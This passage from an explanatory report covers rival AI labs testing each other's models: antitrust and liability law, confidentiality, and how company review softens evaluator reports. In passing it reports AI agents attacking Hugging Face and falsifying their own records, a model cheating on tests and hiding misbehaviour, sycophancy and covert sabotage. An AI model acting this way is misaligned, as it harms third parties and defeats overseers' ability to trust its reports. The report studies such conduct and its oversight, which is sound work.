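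The agreement only partly covers findings about a model's behavioural tendencies. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with misuse in 2025, which a member could reasonably report as a vulnerability. Success at hidden sabotage might count as a capability of concern. Sycophancy is harder to place because, although it arguably compromises a model's "intended functionality", the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities are all attacks, and the Forum created the agreement to manage risks to national security and public safety. A lab that wants to share its sycophancy results with a rival will probably need a separate arrangement.

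### Why an exchange can raise an antitrust question

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) police such agreements, and companies and consumers can also sue.

A court would first ask whether separate companies had made an agreement. Two labs that promise to test each other's models and exchange results have made one, unlike a lab that tests a rival's model and publishes the results on its own. The agreement doesn't need to be in writing, because courts can infer one from how companies behave.

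The court would then look at what the agreement restrains. When competitors fix prices or limit output, courts generally condemn the agreement without studying its effects in detail. They judge most other collaborations under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits and considering whether the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way. Courts normally apply this more lenient test to exchanges of information. An exchange becomes suspect when it helps competitors predict each other's prices, output or plans, since each then has less reason to compete hard.

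A safety motive doesn't by itself make an exchange between competitors lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous structures, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists, thought the decision might stop agencies from excusing a loss of competition because it makes AI safer. A lab defending an exchange would therefore do better to argue that the exchange gives customers safer products and better information, rather than that safety justifies less competition.

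### Results, wording, dates and thresholds

Test results about a model already on sale carry little antitrust risk because they contain no prices, customer lists or business plans, and the rival could have run the same tests itself. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from autumn 2026, compares the exchange of model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques to ordinary cybersecurity cooperation. It places discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation much closer to an antitrust violation.

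A lab's reply to a rival's safety findings can be riskier than the findings themselves. If OpenAI had replied to Anthropic's sycophancy findings in July 2025 by saying that GPT-5 would fix the problem and launch in early August, it would have given a competitor the launch date and a selling point of an unreleased product. Engineers can avoid this by discussing only the model under test. Musk's plan for testing before release would make that much harder, because the tester would be examining the competitor's next product.

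Two labs that agree on a report's wording are jointly deciding what customers will learn about both their products. If they agree to leave out each other's worst findings, customers lose information they could use to choose between the models, and each lab has less reason to fix its own model's problems. This is a good legal reason to refuse a rival the right of approval. A lab that considers a rival's objections but decides alone what to print keeps control of its report. Correcting an error doesn't raise the same concern, since customers benefit from an accurate report.

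The legal risk of **agreeing on a date** depends on what the date is for. A short embargo on a report has a clear purpose, which is to give the rival time to fix a dangerous flaw. An agreement about when to launch a model restricts output. A developer can combine the two by promising to hold a launch until its rival has finished testing. The developer can still read the results and decide on its own to postpone the launch. The legal analysis on Mondaq draws the same distinction between a company that paces its own models and competitors that slow down together.

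**Agreeing on thresholds** means deciding together what score makes a model too dangerous to release. Such an agreement would determine which products reach customers and could shut out a smaller developer whose model does badly on tests designed by its larger competitors. The tool-format problem in 2025 showed how easily this can happen by accident. The labs can publish the tests and scores and let each developer set its own limit. If they want a common limit, a standards body that smaller companies can join would be safer than a private deal. One of the Chamber's experts thought such a body could work under existing law.

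### The state of US guidance

Until December 2024, companies could consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the FTC and the Justice Department had issued in 2000. The two agencies then withdrew them, with the FTC voting 3–2 to do so. Commissioner Bedoya defended the decision in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024), arguing that the guidelines ignored later court rulings and that their safe harbours had no basis in federal antitrust law. A safe harbour is a set of conditions under which a company can expect the authorities to leave it alone. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reported that the agencies also faulted the guidelines for failing to account for AI. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted that the agencies had already withdrawn older safe harbours for information sharing in 2023.

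The agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026. The Justice Department invited comments until 24 April on topics such as information and data sharing, joint licensing and algorithmic pricing, but did not list safety testing among its examples. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way, and there has been no sign of a replacement since. When the Chamber asked its experts about AI safety cooperation in November, the most common answer was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance.

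A 2014 policy statement still offers some narrower protection. In it, the agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A jailbreak warning closely resembles that kind of information, but a sycophancy score doesn't. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September 2026 that the administration was considering an update to cover AI. He added that no AI company had asked to see him about it.

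The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust liability when they exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the defence bill passed by the House would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate had not started debating its version by early November.

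The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If a venture notifies the antitrust agencies, plaintiffs can claim only actual damages from it instead of the usual triple damages. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to coordinated slowdowns by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this protection as only partial. The Act seems to suit a recurring programme of cross-lab evaluation better than a slowdown, though the labs' lawyers would need to check.

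Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Evidence that a model evades monitoring could qualify, but most findings about tone or helpfulness would not. A source quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) said that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, but *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported only that senators had tried to add it.

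Labs that want an answer sooner can describe their plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers advisory opinions. Asking either agency is probably the most useful option for an unusual arrangement like a mutual test, because the answer would address the actual terms. The answer would not bind private plaintiffs or state authorities, although a court might find it persuasive.

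### Does safety cooperation work like a cartel?

*The "Safety" Cartel*, an article in the newsletter aicentral, argues that the leading labs cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete. For instance, a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can launch.

Some officials share part of this worry. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep out new ones. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his team discussed information sharing in AI every day, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that there is already a lawsuit alleging that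 leading developers coordinated to slow technological progress.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Woodward also considered the existing framework sufficient. Among the companies, OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a limited exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

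Others worry that uncertainty will deter companies from legal cooperation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) favours a bill to prevent this. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told a House subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export control law. Miller, however, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

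Kanter's reply is convincing when the exchange ends in publication. Two labs that report faults in each other's models give customers more to compare, which is the opposite of what a cartel would want. The cartel argument is much stronger against joint thresholds and slowdowns, and it has some force against private channels. If the Forum's six members warn each other about a jailbreak, a smaller developer may learn of it only when attackers start using it. The Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership, which would help.

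### What a warning does to the recipient's legal position

Under general principles of US law, a rival's written warning doesn't by itself create the enormous liability that Musk expects. Anyone who sues still has to prove that the company breached a legal duty and caused them harm.

The warning matters most in a negligence case, where a court asks whether the company took reasonable care given the risks it knew of or should have foreseen. A dated letter with prompts that reproduce the problem is strong evidence that the company knew of the risk. If the company ignored the letter, a jury in many states could also consider punitive damages, which punish conscious disregard of a danger. Advertising the model as safe after a credible warning could lead to a separate claim that the company deceived its customers.

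The other side in a lawsuit can usually obtain the letter, since a message from a rival isn't confidential legal advice, and often the engineers' internal messages about it. Lawyers may therefore prefer a phone call, but a call is a poor way to send hundreds of transcripts, and it leaves the testing lab without a clear record of what it disclosed. The Forum acknowledges that participants quickly share less when they fear liability or regulatory penalties. It recommends that taking part in a sharing scheme should not in itself create a duty to report to regulators.

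A warning's value as evidence depends on the quality of the test behind it. A letter based on a test with a broken scaffold should count for little if the recipient reruns the test properly and records the result. A company that investigates promptly and fixes what it finds may be in a better position than one that never received a warning, because it can show that it took care.

The exchange creates a record about the testing lab as well. If a jailbreak also works on the testing lab's own model, the letter helps prove that the lab knew about the technique. If the rival identifies a factual error in the draft and the lab publishes the error anyway, the rival has a stronger case for defamation or false advertising. The lab therefore has a legal reason to take factual corrections seriously, but much less reason to accept requests for a gentler tone, because US law generally protects opinions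 based on disclosed facts.

### Confidentiality terms between rivals

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The answers a model gives to any paying customer are hard to describe as secret, so a lab that tests a rival's model through the public API starts with few of the rival's trade secrets. The terms of service may still restrict what the lab can do with the answers, but under contract law rather than trade secret law.

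A testing lab usually learns a rival's secrets when the two companies discuss the findings. The rival might explain a failure by describing an internal filter or sharing its own logs, and ask the lab to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Such an agreement can cover information that wouldn't qualify as a trade secret, and it can affect findings the lab made before signing. Suppose a lab discovers that a certain phrase disables a safeguard, and the rival then explains why in a confidential call. If the published report includes the explanation, the rival can claim that the lab learned it on the call, even if the lab had already worked it out.

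The testing lab can save a dated copy of its findings before the discussion starts, as a record of what it knew. The agreement's confidentiality terms should also exclude anything the lab already knew, developed independently or could obtain from public sources. Otherwise, a rival could limit what the lab reports by sharing a lot of information in confidence. The testing lab may also want some confidentiality, for instance to stop the rival from training on unpublished test scenarios.

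Confidentiality also has legal limits. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't give the lab a general right to publish the same material.

### Findings about a company preparing to sell shares

An unpublished finding is more sensitive when the tested company is about to sell shares to the public. The legal analysis on Mondaq and the Forum's issue brief don't cover this situation, so ordinary US securities law is the best guide.

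A company offering shares has to file a registration statement, and investors can sue if the statement omits material facts that the law requires. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A flaw that might force the company to withdraw its main product could meet that test, but a problem with badly formatted tool requests almost never would. A rival doesn't take on the company's duty to disclose just by running a test. But employees at either lab who know about a serious finding could break insider-trading law if they buy or sell affected shares, including those of a listed company with a large stake in the developer.

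Lawyers also tend to restrict a company's public statements around an offering, so the tested company may be unwilling to publish a response. The testing lab shouldn't treat that silence as agreement. The tested company may also ask to delay publication until after the sale, which would leave investors to buy without the information. A testing lab that competes for the same investors may instead be tempted to publish a damaging comparison just before the offering. Setting the publication date before testing begins makes it harder for either company to choose the timing for financial reasons.

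## How review by the tested company has changed AI safety reports

The law limits what a tested company can demand, but most of the pressure on a report comes through ordinary comments on a draft. Every real case in this section involves an outside evaluator, not a rival developer. These cases are still the closest direct evidence on whether company review softens a report, because the tested company read the unpublished findings and the evaluator then disclosed something about what changed. No rival lab is known to have published a similar disclosure.

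An outside evaluator usually needs the company's cooperation and gains little from making it look bad, whereas a rival can test a public model with much less help and may win customers with a harsh report. The cases below therefore probably overstate how far a rival would soften its report when only one company tests the other. They also can't show whether two rivals that test each other would soften their reports.

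### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case is the investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. They planned a two-day visit to OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. Their appendix gives the dates when they sent drafts and when OpenAI responded.

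| Draft sent | Evidence behind it | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | About 280 transcripts, many received during the visit | Feedback on 2 August |
| 2 August | The same transcripts | Invitation to a second visit on 5–6 August |
| 7 August | The same transcripts, analysed more fully | Feedback, redactions and a third invitation on 12 August |
| 13 August | The same transcripts | Agreement on 14 August to supply most of the extra data requested |
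| 19 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Feedback and redactions on 20 August |
| 21 August | The same transcripts | Redactions and final edits on 24 August |

OpenAI was reviewing the report while the investigators were still doing the research. The investigators started the first draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent the unfinished draft to their outside accounts on 1 August. The investigators published the final version on 26 August.

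The long exchange improved the report. In the first draft, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete OpenAI's selection of transcripts was. They asked for broader data but offered to publish without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the data would take too long.

During their second visit, the investigators checked how much of the relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. They took a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had sent each other. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the senders of only three of those in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had about 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a much more complete set of transcripts and invited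 them back.

The new data made the findings more serious. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified entries in their own records. If they had published the 7 August draft, readers would have received a milder account. The draft's caveat that the investigators had seen only a minority of the evidence led OpenAI to provide better evidence, probably in part out of self-interest, since publishing that caveat would have embarrassed the company.

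OpenAI also influenced the report before it was written. It chose the dates under investigation and asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The question was reasonable, but it was also the one most likely to produce a mitigating explanation. The agreement ruled out examining whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. A company that can keep awkward questions out of an investigation has less need to request changes to the report. The investigators did publish the list of exclusions, so readers can at least see what is missing.

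### What OpenAI removed and what the authors changed

OpenAI's most visible cut was to excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators' private report contained more than 100, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators kept the excerpts they considered most important and paraphrased some of the others, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets.

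Paraphrasing loses some of the evidence. In one case, the word "Excitement" in square brackets replaces what the agent wrote. In another, the authors left out a passage about an agent's doubts because it wasn't among the thirty and they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it. These losses are small, but readers would use the raw reasoning to judge the agents' motives for themselves. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved, along with technical details of the investigators' methods.

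According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI's own report had essentially no verbatim model reasoning, so readers still got more of this evidence from the investigators. The two reports, at 91 and 37 pages, came out on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had read several drafts of the investigators' report by then, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledged that their assessment had informed OpenAI's analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

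The investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments but didn't list the edits. Without a comment log, readers can't tell whether an edit to emphasis corrected an overstatement or moved a damaging finding to a less prominent place.

That week, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal blog post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), and warned that it might be the last one. The joint report is more restrained, but this is only weak evidence that review softened it, because her colleagues may not have shared her view and people usually write more freely on their own blogs.

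The stronger evidence is a footnote in the report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They said these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and redacting. They didn't say which judgment calls, but fear of losing future invitations would normally push authors to write a gentler report.

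In the same footnote, the authors stood by their substantive claims and conclusions and praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data on request. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, later argued more broadly for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge both the company and the evaluator. She thought a careful reader of the Hugging Face report could interpret it about as well as she could, but acknowledged that the team had not published its prompts or code and that redactions limit such openness.

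Critics argued that nobody should call a report independent when the tested company could redact it, restrict the authors' access and decide whether to invite them again. OpenAI had also given the authors free computing credits, which they valued at about $400,000, although they took no payment. One critic praised the authors' work but objected that OpenAI could advertise an independent investigation without accepting the scrutiny of one. That critic wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary.

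OpenAI did have leverage over the report, as critics say, but there is little sign that it changed the main conclusions. The published version still includes the findings that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had tampered with their own records. Cotra's defence is convincing for findings like these, where the report includes much of the evidence, but much less so for the redacted training details and the questions that OpenAI's terms excluded.

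### METR's earlier reports on OpenAI models

METR had been dealing with OpenAI's reviewers for at least a year by then. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before its publication in August 2025. Sato defended this review as reasonable for a public document and referred readers to the report's "Note on independence". In later reports, METR disclosed OpenAI's approval rights under the same heading.

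Sato's list of redactions included details of the assurance checklist, a set of questions METR had asked OpenAI about the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, so the redaction removed part of the evidence METR had relied on. It may not have changed METR's conclusions, but readers couldn't judge how specific or convincing the assurances were.

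METR published a fuller summary of the assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, but had not independently verified the assurances. In one entry, METR said only that OpenAI had shared confidential information about the assumptions behind a forecast. The forecast set an upper limit of 20 hours for the next six months, meaning that OpenAI's models would probably fail at least half of the software tasks that take a skilled person longer than that. METR had calculated a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes, but said the confidential information had helped it decide that the higher limit was justified. OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion that depended on this information.

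The same evaluation shows why evaluators want to stay in contact with the developer. Eight days after METR first received a version of the model, it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It did, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. An evaluator without the developer's help might have published the original results.

In June 2026, OpenAI again required approval, this time of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) repeated that the review had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone. The report included findings OpenAI might have preferred to leave out. METR had caught the model cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. It also reported that the model had concealed misbehaviour.

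The model's cheating made the headline result unusually easy to present selectively. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave an estimate of about 11 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a very large margin of error. A company could reasonably have argued for any of the three. METR published them all and warned that none was a robust measurement, so OpenAI's reviewers had little to gain by arguing for one of them.

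METR also found the model's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. Because OpenAI had detected and shared these fairly obvious faults, METR thought OpenAI would probably detect more dangerous ones too. METR explained this reasoning and warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might just be better at hiding them. OpenAI would have welcomed the reassurance, but nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI requested it.

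OpenAI had more formal power over the June report than the August one, because it could block parts of the first but only redact the second. Yet METR reported changes of tone only for the August report. That report was much longer, went through more rounds of comments and concerned a public embarrassment, so OpenAI had more to object to. Readers can't tell from the contract terms alone how much a company influenced the wording.

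### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised freedom to publish to the outside evaluators who would soon work in their offices. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Both still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have shifted its position in talks with some evaluators, according to one of Reuters' sources.

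The companies feared that embedded staff would carry their secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having lab employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Either could soften a report, because people tend to criticise a company less freely when its employees are present, and an evaluator that can serve only one lab at a time would find it harder to leave over a dispute.

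Anthropic said that Reuters hadn't accurately described all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. Anthropic's right to approve newcomers' reports gives newcomers a reason to avoid conflict until they have earned its trust, though Anthropic presented the arrangement as a way for them to learn how its models work.

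OpenAI said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The arrangement for the Hugging Face investigation was similar. Such terms protect an evaluator's opinions better than its evidence. Another person with knowledge of the labs' past dealings told Reuters that information needed to judge a model's risk can also be information the labs consider valuable intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

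Reuters also saw a contract that can prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company decides what counts as confidential, it could use such a clause to block any finding based on internal data, even without a formal right to approve the report.

The evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September: independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Protection from retaliation matters as much as control of the text, because an evaluator free to publish one report may still worry about losing access afterwards. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed later that month included independent evaluation but set no rules for it.

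Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but in September it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations in November, and ITPro described what each would do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It can see training data, behaviour that OpenAI has flagged, and records of how the company intervened.
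- METR will carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models in the later stages of training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment. Its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish what it finds.

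These agreements give the evaluators much deeper access than a few days on the premises would. But ITPro's account describes only the access and subject matter, not any terms for reviewing, redacting or approving the reports. Goodfire's position is also unusual because part of its job is to help fix the models it reports on. An evaluator in that role could become reluctant to criticise work it contributed to.

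### How softening happens

In the cases above, OpenAI could influence a report by asking for edits, removing evidence or deciding whether to invite the evaluators back. The evaluators could also soften their own work before OpenAI saw it. Some of these pressures would be weaker for a rival testing a public model, but unlike METR, it could have an incentive to trade favours.

Direct edits are the easiest kind of softening to check, as long as the authors keep their drafts. Some changes that a company requests are legitimate corrections. If OpenAI shows that a tester misread a log, for example, the corrected finding should be milder. Authors can ask whether they would make the same change to a report about a different company. If they wouldn't, the change probably isn't based on the evidence.

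Redaction can weaken a report without changing its conclusions. An author might write that a model "repeatedly planned to deceive its users" and support this with ten excerpts from its reasoning. If the company removes nine of them, the claim becomes less convincing, and critics can dismiss the remaining excerpt as a fluke. This should be a smaller problem between rivals, because tests through a public API reveal few secrets.

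An evaluator's dependence on future access can affect its report even if the company never mentions access. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists which reports involved a partnership with the developer. Of the nine entries from March 2023 to April 2025, only the two on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did not involve the developer. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so METR didn't need its permission. Comparing the tone of the two groups might reveal some softening, but the models also differed in ability and risk, which could affect the tone too.

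Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A rival lab depends less on the tested company, though it can still lose its API access.

Self-censorship is harder to detect because it happens before the company sees anything. An author might write that a model "lied to its users", imagine the company's objection, and change the phrase to "gave inaccurate accounts of its actions". Even a complete log of the company's comments would not show this change, because the company had no reason to object. The footnote in the Hugging Face report is rare evidence that this pressure affects drafting as well as editing. Medical researchers have spent much longer studying a related problem, the influence of sponsors on how results are worded.

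Rival labs that test each other can also soften their reports out of reciprocity, because each has seen how the other treated it last time and expects the same treatment again.

### Reciprocity as a repeated game

A simple invented example shows when mutual leniency could last. Two labs test each other's models in every round, and each publishes either a harsh report or a lenient one. A harsh report states serious findings at full strength, which is what readers should want. A lab gains 1 point when it publishes a harsh report, perhaps through publicity or new customers, and loses 3 points when it is the subject of one.

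If both labs are lenient, each gets 0. If only one is harsh, it gets 1 and the other loses 3. If both are harsh, each gets 1 − 3 = −2.

In a single round, each lab does better by being harsh, whatever the other does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the other is lenient, and −2 instead of −3 if the other is harsh. Both labs therefore publish harsh reports, which leaves them worse off than if both had been lenient but gives readers two honest reports.

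Repeating the exercise changes the labs' incentives. Suppose each lab stays lenient until one publishes a harsh report, and then both publish harsh reports in every later round. The labs value a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the same payoff now. The discount factor is lower if the labs are impatient or doubt there will be another round.

A lab that stays lenient gets 0 in every round. A lab that breaks the pattern gets 1 now and −2 in every later round, so its total is:

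1 − 2δ − 2δ² − 2δ³ − … = 1 − 2δ/(1 − δ)

Leniency holds when this total is no better than 0:

1 − 2δ/(1 − δ) ≤ 0
1 − δ ≤ 2δ
δ ≥ 1/3

The threat is credible because once one lab is always harsh, the other's best response is to be harsh too. If a harsh report gives its publisher a gain of g and does its subject a greater harm, c, leniency can hold when δ is at least g/c. Two labs can therefore protect each other more easily when the harm is large relative to the gain.

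The result depends heavily on the assumption that the labs don't know which round will be the last. If both knew, neither would have a reason to be lenient in that round, or therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Leniency also fails if the labs see less than a one-in-three chance of another round each time, even if they are perfectly patient.

A milder punishment also makes leniency harder to sustain. If the labs forgive each other after one harsh round, a lab that breaks the pattern gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so δ must be at least 1/2. The same threshold applies if the punishment is permanent but a lab notices a break only half the time. Real labs could easily miss a break, because an unfavourable report might just describe a bad model.

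Exchanging drafts could make it easier for two labs to stay lenient with each other. A lab that saw a harsh draft could strengthen its own criticism before publication, so the other lab would lose the advantage of being harsh in the same round. If the labs exchange only results, each learns less about how the other plans to present them.

An outside evaluator could make leniency harder to maintain by publishing the same findings. A harsh report from the rival would then do less additional damage. If that damage fell from 3 to 1, two harsh reports would leave each lab with 0, the same as two lenient ones. The threshold for δ would rise to 1, so labs that valued the future any less than that would have no reason to protect each other.

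The example also assumes that both labs have equal stakes and care only about these payoffs. Many researchers would refuse to suppress a serious finding even if their employer would benefit, and a lab caught doing so could lose more than it had saved. Even when δ is high enough, leniency is only one possible outcome, because two labs that expect harsh reports from each other will keep writing them.

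In the 2025 exercise, each lab published serious criticism of the other's models, so they don't appear to have been completely lenient with each other. Both could still have toned down other findings.

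## What medical research shows about sponsors, rivals and the wording of results

A few AI reports can show that a tested company influenced the text, but not how often this happens or whether it changes what readers believe. Medical researchers have far more cases to study. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, often have input into the papers, and sometimes test their drug against a competitor's. All the evidence in this section comes from medical and nutrition research.

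### Sponsors' control over publication

Before a clinical trial begins, its organisers send an ethics committee a detailed plan of the study, called a protocol. Protocols often state who owns the data and who may publish, so they can reveal sponsor's rights that the published paper leaves out.

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, examined 44 protocols for company-initiated trials from 1994–95. The BMJ reported that they used Danish protocols because they couldn't get access to British ones. In 22 of the trials, the sponsor either owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and 18 more had other constraints, such as a right to review it. Sponsors could see the data as they came in during 16 trials, and in another 16 they could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of these arrangements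 were disclosed in the published trial reports.

The researchers found much the same in 44 protocols from 2004. Health Care Renewal's *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006) reports that 61% of them provided for ownership or approval by the sponsor, and 32% had other constraints.

A sponsor can also write the paper. *Ghost authorship in industry-initiated randomised trials* covers 44 trials approved by the same Danish committees in 1994–95. No protocol or publication explicitly stated that the doctors who ran the trial were responsible for writing the manuscript.

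Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, studied a much larger sample of 647 protocols for trials with some company involvement. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the protocols between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned an agreement about publication, 393 (86%) let the company reject a manuscript or at least review it. The researchers had to count these two very different powers together because the wording was often too ambiguous to tell them apart.

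The researchers then compared the protocols with the published papers. They found papers for 268 trials whose agreements they had been able to read. Of these papers, 197 didn't mention the agreement, and another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish as they liked, though the protocols for 18 of those 25 documented a restriction. Readers could therefore conclude very little when a paper disclosed no restriction.

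In *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) used freedom-of-information requests to get documents for 42 more recent trials, which Danish committees had approved in late 2012 and early 2013. Sponsors could review drafts in 30 of them and delay publication in 21. The trial researchers could ignore the sponsor's comments in 14 trials but had to comply in 13, which comes close to giving the sponsor a right of approval. The study team had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so it couldn't publish detailed examples.

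These findings show only what sponsors were allowed to do. Kasenda and colleagues didn't ask the researchers whether companies had used these rights, and couldn't estimate how far the agreements had changed or delayed the papers. They also accepted that a short delay can be reasonable, for instance while a company applies for a patent.

### Favourable numbers and favourable conclusions

Another group of studies compares the findings of company-funded and independent research. Lundh and colleagues combined 75 such papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. They reported risk ratios, which compare how often something happens in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

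Company-funded studies had favourable results for efficacy (how well a treatment works) 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They had favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, the shares for company-funded studies would be about 64% and 67%.

The two ratios shouldn't be subtracted from each other, because they come from overlapping but different sets of papers. Still, they suggest that most of the difference was already in the results before anyone wrote a conclusion. Six papers also checked whether each study's conclusions matched its results. The two matched less often in company-funded studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), so wording seems to have had some effect of its own.

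Lundh and colleagues couldn't explain the favourable results with the usual checks of study quality. Company-funded trials did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Companies may mostly pay for large trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would be an innocent explanation. They may also make their drugs look better by choosing a weak comparison or leaving disappointing trials unpublished.

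The evidence is much weaker for harmful side effects, which have more in common with AI safety findings. The 2017 review found a ratio of 1.37, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so company-funded studies could have been either more or less likely to report favourable results on harm. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (Seehusen and Koren, 2013), which summarised the review's previous edition for family doctors, gave a seemingly clearer ratio of 1.87 (1.54 to 2.27). The 2017 update no longer supports using that older figure as proof that sponsors hide harms.

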